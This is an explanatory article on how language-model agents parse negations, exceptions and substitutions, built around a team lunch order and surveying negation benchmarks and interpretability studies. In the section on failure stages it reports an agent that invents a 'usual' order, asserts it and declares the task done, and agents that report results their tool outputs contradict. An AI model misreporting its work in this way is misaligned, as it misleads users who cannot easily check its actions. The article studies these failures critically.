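# How language-model agents handle negations, exceptions and substitutions in user requests

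## What do negations, exceptions and substitutions ask an agent to do?

A language-model agent is a computer program that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out by operating other software: it searches a website, places an order, edits files. Many requests tell the agent what to leave out, whom a rule does not cover, or what to change from the usual. An office worker ordering lunch might write:

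> "Reorder our usual team lunch, no peanuts in anything, vegetarian for everyone except Priya, and swap the cola for sparkling water; if there is none, ask me."

An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which writes by making these predictions one after another. On its own, the model produces only text. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes agents as systems that can also call tools, browse the web, and write and run code. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that it writes and ordinary software executes, such as `add_item(person="Tom", dish="vegetable curry")`. In most agents, the model reasons about the next step, issues a tool call, reads the result, and repeats this loop until it treats the job as done.

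### The lunch order as a set of operations

"Our usual team lunch" refers to a default, which is what happens if the user says nothing more. Here the default is a past order. Suppose the team is Priya, Tom, Mei and Luis, and each usually has a cola.

"No peanuts in anything" is a prohibition, an instruction not to do something. It is also an exclusion clause, because it removes members from a set. If M is the set of dishes on the menu and P is the set of dishes that contain peanuts, the agent may choose only from M \ P (read "M minus P"), the dishes in M that are not in P. In general, the agent may choose only from A \ E, where A is the set of all candidates and E is the set of excluded ones.

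The usual order already contains peanuts, so an agent has to take something out to obey the prohibition. If the order form started out empty, the agent could comply by doing nothing.

"Vegetarian for everyone except Priya" is a rule with an exception clause, a part that marks where the rule does not apply. This time the subtraction is on people. If T is the team, the rule covers T \ {Priya}. With V for the vegetarian dishes, and ∩ for "in both sets", the permitted dishes are:

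- Tom, Mei and Luis: (M \ P) ∩ V
- Priya: M \ P

"Swap the cola for sparkling water" is a substitution, which overwrites one field of a record and leaves the others unchanged. If the default record is d = {dish: beef curry, drink: cola}, the new record is d[drink := sparkling water]. The last clause is a conditional fallback, so the agent should place the order if the restaurant has sparkling water and otherwise stop and ask. Keeping the cola or choosing lemonade without asking violates that clause, even if the user would have been happy with lemonade.

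| Person | Usual order | Correct order, if sparkling water is in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | Chicken noodles with peanuts, cola | Chicken noodles without peanuts, sparkling water |
| Tom | Beef curry, cola | Vegetable curry, sparkling water |
| Mei | Tofu noodles with peanuts, cola | Tofu noodles without peanuts, sparkling water |
| Luis | Vegetable fried rice, cola | Vegetable fried rice, sparkling water |

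The request does not specify what should replace Tom's beef. The table is based on the assumptions that the restaurant sells a vegetable version of the same curry and that this version has no peanuts. The second assumption matters because the peanut ban covers new dishes as well as old ones. An agent could remove the peanuts from last week's meals and then give Tom a vegetable satay with peanut sauce. It would have followed each clause once but still got the order wrong, because correctness depends on the end state, meaning what is in the cart when the agent stops.

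### How far a "no" reaches

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cue (the word or prefix that introduces the negation), the negated event, and the scope (the part of the sentence whose meaning changes). In its example, "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", the cue is "not", the event is the going, and the scope ends at the comma, so the trip to the theater is not negated.

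A negation can cover several items joined by "or", which is easy to miss. Arkoudas, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues (2022) treat "no peppers or onions" as a ban on both toppings in *PIZZA*, a dataset of pizza and drink orders paired with their meanings. This reading follows the logical rule that not (p or q) is the same as (not p) and (not q). An agent that applies "no" only to peppers will fail to exclude onions.

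In the lunch request, "in anything" applies the peanut ban to all four meals, including Priya's. "Except Priya" applies only to the vegetarian rule. If the agent applies the exception to both rules, Priya gets peanuts, which is probably the worst mistake it could make with this order. Working out which parts of a request belong together is a general problem, and it is one reason computer-readable orders often nest items inside one another instead of listing labels.

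Sometimes the wording of a request leaves its scope ambiguous. Arkoudas and colleagues give the example of four pizzas, "half with ham and half with peppers", which could mean two pizzas of each kind or four pizzas each split down the middle. An agent can ask the user which is meant or guess.

### The many forms of "no"

Petcu and colleagues built their taxonomy for search systems. Its main division separates negation added by an operator such as "not" or "un-" from negation that is part of an ordinary word's meaning.

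| Type | Typical markers | In a lunch request |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | no, not, none | "no peanuts" |
| Exclusion, by exceptor | except, besides, but | "everyone except Priya" |
| Exclusion, by quantifier | all, some and none, set against each other | "all meals are vegetarian" against "some meals are not" |
| Affixal | un-, non-, -less, -free | "peanut-free" |
| Implicit | avoid, refuse, exclude, lack | "avoid peanuts" |
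| Contrasting | pairs of opposites | "mild" against "hot" |

"No peanuts", "peanut-free" and "avoid peanuts" all put the same constraint on a food order, but a program that scanned for the word "not" would miss all three.

An exceptor subtracts items from a set, and the items it removes still fit the rest of the description. In the film search "Movies with Tom Hanks besides Forrest Gump", the unwanted film is also a Tom Hanks movie. Most negation is opposition instead, meaning that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. People also find exceptors harder to judge. When annotators checked the examples that Petcu and colleagues had generated, they disagreed most about the exceptors. The types overlap in practice, since a query with the word "avoiding", which negates implicitly, can amount to a subtraction.

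A second taxonomy from the same year deals more directly with commands. *From No to Know* (Vatsa, Bharati and colleagues, 2025), which covers models that handle images and sound as well as text, treats prohibitions such as "Don't go!" as a separate type. It does the same for negation inside a condition ("If you don't come, I'll be sad"), where a model has to handle the "if" and the "not" together. "Swap" doesn't fit well in either taxonomy, because it asks for one thing to be removed and another put in its place without using a negative word.

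### What an exception leaves open

Does "vegetarian for everyone except Priya" mean that Priya must have meat?

Trinh (2025), in *Cardinal determiners and the clausal analysis of exceptives*, argues that "All students except John came to the party" is true only if John is a student, John did not come, and all the other students did. The first condition gives an agent a useful check. If a user exempts Priya from a rule about the team's meals and no Priya is on the team list, either the list is wrong or the agent has misread the request. The second condition applies less well to instructions. The user most likely means that Priya's meal doesn't have to follow the rule, not that the meal must break it.

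The same question comes up with "unless", where researchers have studied it more closely. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) wanted to translate rules for robots into logic. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, they define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". They reject the stronger reading, "exactly one of A and B", using the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This sentence means that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. Listeners may also infer that she stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely. Because the speaker can cancel that inference, it is not part of what the sentence means.

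*Exceptive Conditionals* (von Fintel, 1991) gives "unless" a stronger meaning, treating it like "except". On this view, "unless" subtracts some circumstances from the set that a rule covers and also implies that they are the only exception. Part of the evidence is that two "unless" clauses joined by "and" sound wrong ("unless you fail the final and unless you make less than a C"), as expected if each clause gives the only exception.

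In *Unless*, Nadathur and Lassiter showed 155 native English speakers 20 red and blue marbles and asked them to judge sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue". All the red marbles had dots, and the number of blue marbles with dots varied. When no blue marble had a dot, 98% of the answers were "true". When some did, the figure was between 41% and 66%. If "unless" strictly meant "exactly one", those middle figures should have been close to the rate at which participants accepted plainly false sentences, about 2%. When every blue marble had a dot, agreement fell to 15%, which the bare "if not" definition does not predict either. Nadathur and Lassiter explain that "unless" is out of place when the exception makes no difference. So listeners have a strong habit of reading "unless" as "exactly one", but a speaker can override it.

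A sensible agent applies the rule outside the exception and looks elsewhere for guidance in the cases the exception covers. Priya's usual meal is chicken noodles, so the agent can follow that default. If her usual meal had been a vegetable dish, an agent that took the exception as a command would have replaced it with meat that nobody asked for.

A user can also say in advance what to do if the exception applies. Troquard and colleagues write "A unless B, in which case C" as two conditions that must both hold: if not B, then A; and if B, then C. The drinks clause has this form, because it tells the agent to get sparkling water unless there is none, in which case it should ask. Real rules often add another exception on top of the first.

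### Where a clause can get lost

If Mei's noodles arrive with peanuts in them, the peanuts alone don't reveal the cause. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, describe an agent's work as a sequence in which the model interprets a goal, plans, calls tools, observes the results, revises and delivers an outcome. They argue for recording where in that sequence a failure arose, because the same symptom can come from the model, the software around it or an outside service. For example, Mei could get the same noodles because the agent never sent the special instructions or because the restaurant's ordering system discarded them.

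An agent can miss a clause at the first step, when it reads the request. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, separates misunderstanding a user's constraints from writing a malformed command and from going ahead without information the agent should have asked for. *FAMA* (2026), a framework for improving open-source agents, describes an agent that processes a return when the customer meant an exchange. In the lunch example, the equivalent mistake would be to remove the cola without adding its replacement.

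Next, the agent has to find out what "usual" means and then which dishes contain peanuts. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, trace a run in which a user asked for their usual meal from the restaurant Sweetgreen. The agent, running the model Kimi-K3, never opened the past orders. It put together a plausible combination from the restaurant's menu, asserted that this was the usual order, and reported the task complete at step 43. The researchers then had another model take over from step 3, one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of recovering from mistakes. This model opened the order history and found four Sweetgreen orders, two of which included the Kale Caesar, so it still had to infer what the user's usual meal was.

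Even after an agent has read a clause correctly and used it in a search, it still has to include the clause in the tool call. Errors at this step often go unnoticed because the output is well formed, so nothing later in the system can detect from its form that it is wrong. If the model omits the argument that removes peanuts, for example, the call is still a valid order for noodles with peanuts. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which models tended to invent a plausible value when one was missing instead of asking for it. Agents can also mishandle corrections. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of graded agent steps, one agent looks up an order with a placeholder number after the user has supplied the corrected one. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), the words "a pizza with cheese, wait no cheese" become an order with both cheese and no cheese.

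Agents can also forget things during long tasks. *FAMA* describes agents that lose track of unfinished parts of a request as the conversation grows, or that stop too early. A model can take in only a limited amount of material at once, and the agents that Hu and colleagues tested kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, on tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. The request stayed available throughout, but an early screenshot of last week's receipt, for example, would have been dropped. An instruction such as "If there is none, ask me" seems especially easy to forget, because the agent reads it at the start and may not need it until checkout.

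The last stage is the report to the user. *Counsel* has a separate category for agents that tell the user something their own tool results contradict, such as the wrong refund amount. Users of a typical shopping assistant see its messages but not its tool calls, so if the agent writes that it has ordered four peanut-free lunches, they have little reason to check before the food comes.

### How researchers test agents on such requests

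A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare models. An agent's score often depends on the end state. Strict scoring matters a lot because partial credit can make an agent that drops one clause look nearly as good as one that drops none. The Sweetgreen run earned 83% of the available points for finding the right restaurant and filling a cart. It still counted as a failure, because the benchmark required the agent to meet every criterion and the cart did not match the user's history.

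Researchers test whether a model responds to the negation itself by using minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the feature under study, such as "lunches with peanuts" and "lunches without peanuts". Petcu and colleagues pair two such queries with two documents, one right for each query, and give credit only if the model ranks the right document first for both. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the documents the same way for both queries, so it gets only one right and scores nothing for the pair. It would have scored 50% if each query were marked separately.

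## How often do current models miss a negation?

Recent commercial models often give the same answer to a question and its negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents 105,048 minimal pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it changed its answer for the negated version only 48.0% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60.3% of the time.

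It is much less clear whether such a model would put onions on a pizza after reading "no onions". People don't normally ask what is not the capital of Spain, and following a command is a different task from answering a quiz question.

### What the rates mean for 100 questions

The pairs come from six existing benchmarks. Two test factual knowledge (PopQA and RippleEdits), two test reasoning about invented worlds (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds), and two ask about pictures (GQA and PTR). Yoon and colleagues negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and kept the rest of the input the same. They then scored the answers in sequence:

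1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. If so, did its answer to the negated question differ in meaning from its original answer?
3. If it did, was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a city?

If a model doesn't know the capital of Spain, its answers can't show whether it understood "not", so the evaluation excludes questions the model got wrong in their original form. This removes many questions, since even the two commercial models answered only a little over half of the originals correctly.

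When a question it had answered correctly was negated, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer about 52% of the time, gave a different answer of the right kind about 46% of the time, and produced something else, such as a non-answer, about 2% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were about 40%, 57% and 3%.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Answers repeated under negation, per 100 correct |
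|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 39% | 71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61 |
| OLMo 3 7B (text only) | 32% | 54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37 |

The "B" figures give the number of parameters in billions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. All of these models except GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are open, which means anyone can download and run them.

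These rates are averages over benchmarks that differ a good deal. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 73.7% of the time on the picture questions from GQA, but only 34.9% of the time on SynthWorlds. The rates also slightly overstate how well the models do, because in the last step the grader is instructed to ignore whether the new answer is true.

The open models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they had given it with more confidence, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. Models also tended to give certain answers whenever a question was negated. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will usually be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models changed their answer less often when the one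 they tended to give under negation was also the one to avoid. Yoon and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer too weakly, and they propose a training method to strengthen that mechanism.

### Is it a fair question?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has almost unlimited correct answers, none useful. A person who got this question by text might well assume a typing error and reply "Madrid". A model that does the same has arguably made a sensible guess about what the user wanted. Yoon and colleagues report no human scores on these questions, so there is no way to tell how much of the 40% or 52% comes from models treating the negation as a mistake.

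GPT-5.6 Luna checked each question for grammar, for ambiguity and for whether the negation covered the whole of the original statement, which removed 17% of the pairs. Most of the rejected questions failed the negation check, usually because of "never", which can add a meaning about time ("What is never the capital of India?"). But it was instructed not to fail a question merely for being unusual in ordinary conversation, so strange questions remained if they were well formed.

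Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, repeated itself less than either commercial model in the table, even though it answered fewer of the original questions correctly. This is hard to explain by general ability. Gemma may handle "not" better, or it may just be more willing to take an odd question literally.

GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repeat matched GPT-5.6 Luna's in 98% of cases. This suggests the grading was generally reliable, but the sample contained only answers from Gemma 3 12B, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna graded itself fairly.

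Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers usually call reasoning. Yoon and colleagues don't state whether the two commercial models had this setting switched on. This matters for agents because, if it was off, the results only show how the models answer without intermediate steps. An agent that plans before each tool call might do considerably better.

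The final benchmark also omits commands. The researchers built a fifth version of each question that used an instruction in place of a negated sentence, but they removed it, so the results don't show how the models would respond to "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain". I would guess that the models would fail less often there, since someone might actually make that request.

### The same question in four formats

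An earlier study, *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025), shows how much the format of a test can matter. It uses the term "negation blindness" for cases where a model answers a question correctly and then gives the same answer to its negation. The researchers gave models a passage, such as one about Jimi Hendrix, and asked who did, and who did not, set fire to his guitar at a festival in 1967. The models had to answer freely, fill in a blank, choose from four options or reply yes or no.

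Claude 3.5 Haiku showed negation blindness on 26% of all questions when it answered freely and on 53% when it filled in a blank. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 34% with free answers to 68% with multiple choice. The facts and the models stayed the same, so the format alone roughly doubled the failure rate. A failure rate is therefore not very meaningful without the question format.

These percentages are also out of all questions, while Yoon and colleagues' figures are out of only those the model first got right. On that second base, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated itself on about 31 of every 100 questions in the free format. The tests are too different to compare this fairly with the higher rate of 40 for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. One likely reason for the gap is that Kim and colleagues supplied a passage, which often mentions other people the model can name.

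The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026) reports very different accuracy for negation written as a prefix and negation written as the separate word "not", although the meaning was identical.

### "Should" and "should not"

Two audits from 2026 tested negation in moral judgments. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should rob the store and, separately, with the proposal that he should not. Each model responded 30 times to each wording.

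Elkins and Chun's *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) compared "should" and "should not" wordings across 23 models and 39,975 decisions. In a scenario about a robbery, they counted a response as endorsing the robbery if the model agreed that it should happen or disagreed that it should not. A model with a stable opinion would endorse the robbery at about the same rate under both wordings.

| Group of models | 16-model audit: "should" | 16-model audit: "should not" | 23-model audit: "should" | 23-model audit: "should not" |
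|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 77% | 29% | 80% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 25% | 40% |
| Mainly commercial Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 31% | 27% |

The small open models in the 16-model audit were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. The commercial ones included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The audits share many models, so their similar results do not independently confirm each other.

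The small models' 77% endorsement rate under "should not" means that they disagreed with 77% of the "should not" proposals, not that they recommended robbery when told not to. They also disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals.

The small models mostly rejected both wordings, which rules out the explanation that they were simply agreeing with the prompt, as language models often do. Elkins and Chun check for this by adding the two agreement rates. If p₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and p₁ the rate of agreement with "should not", a consistent model in a forced choice has p₀ + p₁ = 1. A sum above 1 indicates a tendency to agree, and a sum below 1 a tendency to disagree. The small open models came to 0.46, the US models to 0.92 and the Chinese group to 1.16, so only the Chinese group leaned towards agreement, and only slightly.

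Elkins and Chun interpret the small models' sum of 0.46 as negation-blindness, meaning that the models ignored "not". But a model that tends to answer "disagree" to any proposal about a grim dilemma would produce the same sum.

The individual scenarios don't settle whether the models ignore "not". In the robbery scenario, the small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and never with "should not rob". If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed with both about equally often, so the word did affect their answers, but in the wrong direction. Elkins and Chun also say the models ignored "not" in a military scenario, in which a soldier has orders to fire on a building. The small models scored 100% endorsement with both wordings there. On the audit's own scale, that means they agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent.

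Two human annotators also read 198 responses, including the models' explanations for their decisions. The scale had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but the annotators rejected 39 of them. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed the act. For example, a model might mark "disagree" next to "should not rob" and then explain why robbery is wrong. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that genuine endorsement across the models was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so the large increase under negation disappears.

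The audits therefore seem to measure, at least in part, confusion about what "disagree" refers to. This is still a failure to handle a negated sentence, and it could matter for an agent, because software usually acts on the decision field and not on the explanation next to it. But it is not evidence that models are inclined to do what a sentence forbids. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* loses this distinction when it cites the 77% as the rate at which open-source models "endorse prohibited actions".

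The 16-model audit required models to give their decision before their explanation, which favors snap answers. The 23-model audit asked models to think the problem through first, but the group results were similar. Elkins and Chun note that they tested opinions about what other people should do, not whether a model obeys an instruction, and they treat any link between the two as a hypothesis.

Commercial models differed widely. The audits score each model on its largest swing in endorsement across four wordings, from 0 for complete stability to 1 for complete reversal. Two of the wordings are longer and add conditions such as "even if it means he must rob the store", so the score covers more than negation. In the 16-model audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.18. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 in that audit and 0.00 in the other, which suggests that small differences may not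 be reliable.

### Do larger models do worse?

For several years, the evidence suggested that language models might miss negations. Kassner and Schütze concluded in 2020 that transformer models, the design behind nearly all current language models, do not learn the meaning of negation. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) describes that result and adds its own tests. In these, BERT, an early language model from Google, and two similar models did much worse after the researchers negated part of a text.

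In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), larger models did better on ordinary prompts and worse on negated ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. This would be expected if a model ignored "not", since any improvement on the original task would lower its score on the opposite task by the same amount. The researchers suggested that large models might treat the rare negation word as a grammatical error and ignore it. This conjecture is close to the typing-error reading of the question about Spain.

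*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested GPT-3, its successor InstructGPT, and the open GPT-Neo models. On tests of reasoning with negation, making GPT-Neo larger had almost no effect, and the largest version was often worse. *Beyond Positive Scaling*, by Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, had already found that performance on negated questions could fall as models grew, fall and then rise, or rise throughout. Performance came closer to improving steadily with size when they used stronger prompts or stronger model families.

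In newer results, larger models mostly do better. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, tested nine open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families. The models judged whether a statement followed from a short text. The statements came in pairs such as "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA". On a set of factual texts, negation cut accuracy by 28% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B but only 1.7% for Llama 3 70B. On a set of image captions, where the text leaves more unstated, accuracy fell by 8% even for Llama 3 70B.

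The same trend appears in other tests. Kim and colleagues found less negation blindness in larger Llama 3.1 models in all four formats. In the multiple-choice format, the rate was 37 percentage points lower for the 405B version than for the 8B version. The three Gemma 3 models tested by Yoon and colleagues also improved with size. Inverse scaling on negated prompts is best regarded as a finding about models from 2022 and 2023.

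### Other languages and ordinary sentences

Vrabcová and colleagues tested models in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. Negation reduced performance most in Czech, and on the image captions the difference between Czech and every other language was statistically significant. The researchers suggest this may be because Czech often marks a single negation on several words in a sentence, and because the models had probably seen less Czech than English or German during training.

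Other recent work reports better results. *NegNLI-BR*, a 2026 benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, distinguishes between negations that change whether one statement follows from another and negations that don't. Many recent open models, including some of the smaller ones, handled these negations well. Translation seems to be even easier. The six open models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) translated negation reliably between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

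These results are compatible with the high failure rates elsewhere because the tasks differ. To translate a sentence, a model only has to reproduce the "not" in the other language. To judge a statement, it has to compare the statement with a text. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", it has to reject the answer that comes most readily and find another. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this distinction. Most models in that study were nearly perfect on ordinary prompts and significantly worse on negated ones, but measurements of their internal activity showed that they responded to the negation even when it did not change their answers.

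Models can still fail on ordinary sentences when a test requires precision. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests whether a model can pick out the true negation of a whole sentence from similar-looking alternatives. According to Elkins and Chun's summary of the results, models often fail. This skill is closer to what an agent needs for "vegetarian for everyone except Priya", where it must both notice the exception and apply it to the right part of the request.

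### Does reasoning help?

The available comparisons suggest that reasoning often makes models more stable. In the 16-model audit, the version of xAI's Grok 4.1 without reasoning had an instability score of 0.47, and the version with reasoning scored 0.20. The 23-model audit found a similar drop. Other model families in the 23-model audit improved less, and reasoning made some combinations of model and scenario less stable.

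Kim and colleagues compared the standard Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained to reason at greater length. Negation blindness in free answers fell from 46.9% to 17.4%, and accuracy on the negated questions rose from 49.7% to 80.6%. Accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by about three points. Asking a model to work step by step was less reliable. It helped Claude 3.5 Haiku in every format but made GPT-3.5 slightly worse on yes-or-no questions.

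All of these are older or smaller models. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on minimal pairs of this kind for the strongest current models with reasoning switched on. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are the newest models with published rates, and neither is its developer's most capable model. The high failure rates come from models that may have answered without reasoning, on questions that users rarely ask.

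## Why do models produce what they were told to avoid?

A model that writes a forbidden word has often responded to the prohibition, but too weakly. Measurements inside several open models show that "not" usually moves the model's scores in the right direction, even on many prompts where the original answer still scores highest. Sometimes, though, naming the forbidden word makes it more likely. Researchers disagree about why the original answer has an advantage.

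### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 28 in one of the models below and 32 in another. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "the capital of Spain" the list for "Spain" can pick up information from "capital". Feed-forward networks then transform each token's list separately, and they seem to supply many of the associations the model learned in training.

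After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token w is e^z(w) divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary, where z(w) is the logit of w. The relative probability of two tokens therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Madrid" has a logit 2 higher than "Paris", it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A negation can lower the logit of "Madrid" and still leave it the most likely token.

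The logit lens applies this final conversion to an earlier layer to show which words rank highest at that point. To test what causes an answer, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they switch off a component and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt, with and without the negation, and copy numbers from one run into the other. If copying them at a certain layer brings "Madrid" back, the numbers at that layer carried the effect of the negation.

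### Semantic pressure

Telling a model not to use a word works better for some words than for others. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this with 2,500 prompts on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt had one natural answer, as in "The capital of France is ___". The model had to reply with exactly one word, first without restrictions and then after being told not to use the natural answer. Rana sampled 16 replies to each prompt with the ban in place, or 40,000 in total.

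Rana defines semantic pressure, written P₀, as the probability that the model's first word is the target before anyone forbids it. The measure adds up the probabilities of the word's different spellings ("Paris", "paris", "PARIS") and counts only complete words, so "Parisian" does not count. The curve that best fits the results is

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

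For a word with a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is about 6%. For a word with a pressure of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The observed rates rise in a similar way:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Replies that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
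| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

The ban works to some extent, since a word with a pressure of 0.9 would otherwise appear about 90% of the time. Pressure is a poor predictor of whether the word appears in any single reply, where the curve's pseudo-R² is only 0.165 (1 is a perfect fit).

These prompts are unusually hard because they leave the model few good alternatives. Rana kept a prompt only if another model, which had not seen the target word, gave that word as its best answer. A model that has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" must either break the ban or answer wrongly. A ban on peanuts still leaves plenty of dishes to choose from, so I expect a model to violate it less often than these figures suggest.

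### Why a ban works on one prompt and fails on another

Rana took the model's single most likely reply to each prompt under the ban and counted it as a failure if it contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures.

Part of this gap comes from how failure is defined, because a prompt only counts as a failure if the forbidden word is still likely. Where the two groups separate in the model is more informative. The logit lens shows almost no probability for the target word until layer 22 of the 28 (Rana numbers them from 0 to 27). Without the ban, the word then reaches a probability of 0.93 or 0.94 in both groups. With the ban, it falls back to 0.22 in successes but still reaches 0.86 in failures.

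In the last layer, the feed-forward network raises the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 when the model fails to avoid the word and by 9.7 when it succeeds. Attention lowers the logit by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, a much smaller difference. Other things being equal, the feed-forward difference of 2.7 logits makes the forbidden word about 15 times as likely relative to any other given word.

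Rana then used activation patching on 250 prompts, replacing the activations at the start of the answer with those from the run without the ban. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, patching after layer 26 raised that word's probability by 0.24. Patching at layer 17 or earlier had almost no effect, which suggests that the ban affects the answer in the later layers. Rana also reports a rise of 0.38 at layer 27, but we learn little from this because that is the last layer, and replacing its output reproduces the answer the model gives without the ban.

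In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so in this sample the ban had on average made the forbidden word more likely. But the sample contained equal numbers of prompts from each pressure band, and about a fifth of its failures came from the lowest band, where bans backfire most, compared with a tenth in the full dataset.

### Does naming a word make it more likely?

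Mentioning a word can make a model more likely to produce it, an effect researchers call priming. Rana found that telling a model not to use a word raised that word's probability in 27% of failures, where the model used the word anyway, and 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out. In the remaining 33%, it made little difference.

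Priming looks strongest at low pressure, where the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in failures. I think this change of direction mostly follows from how failures are defined, though Rana argues that it does not, because a word that starts below 20% can rarely become the model's top answer without gaining probability. It is more informative that only 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts led to this kind of failure.

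Rana's measurements don't support the idea that priming happens because the model attends to "Paris" in "Do not use the word Paris" and neglects the "Do not". The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Attention only shows where a head takes its information from. Earlier research on GPT-2 Small found heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, so attention to "Paris" can make the model more or less likely to write it.

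Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, compare priming to ironic rebound, a psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear find it harder to keep the thought away. They gave nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, instructions such as "Do not mention the Eiffel", followed by filler text of varying length. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

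A word tends to be more likely soon after any mention of it, with or without a "not", so this comparison can't show that the prohibition itself backfired. A better test would compare "do not mention X" with an instruction to mention X.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment, and either told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or added no instruction. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect the concept from the model's internal numbers. The concept was usually easiest to detect when the model had to include it, somewhat harder when it was forbidden, and much harder when the prompt left it out. If the model had shown the full white bear effect, the concept would have been easiest to detect when it was forbidden.

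The model mentioned the target concept in 10% of its texts when given no instruction, and in none when told to avoid it. The zero may partly reflect the researchers' decision to exclude rule-breaking texts from their analyses of the ban. Under the ban, the texts also drifted slightly towards the forbidden subject, by an average of 0.012 on the study's measure of similarity in meaning. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

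Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, but did not test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested an indirect ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The concept remained detectable, and the texts drifted towards it by the same 0.012.

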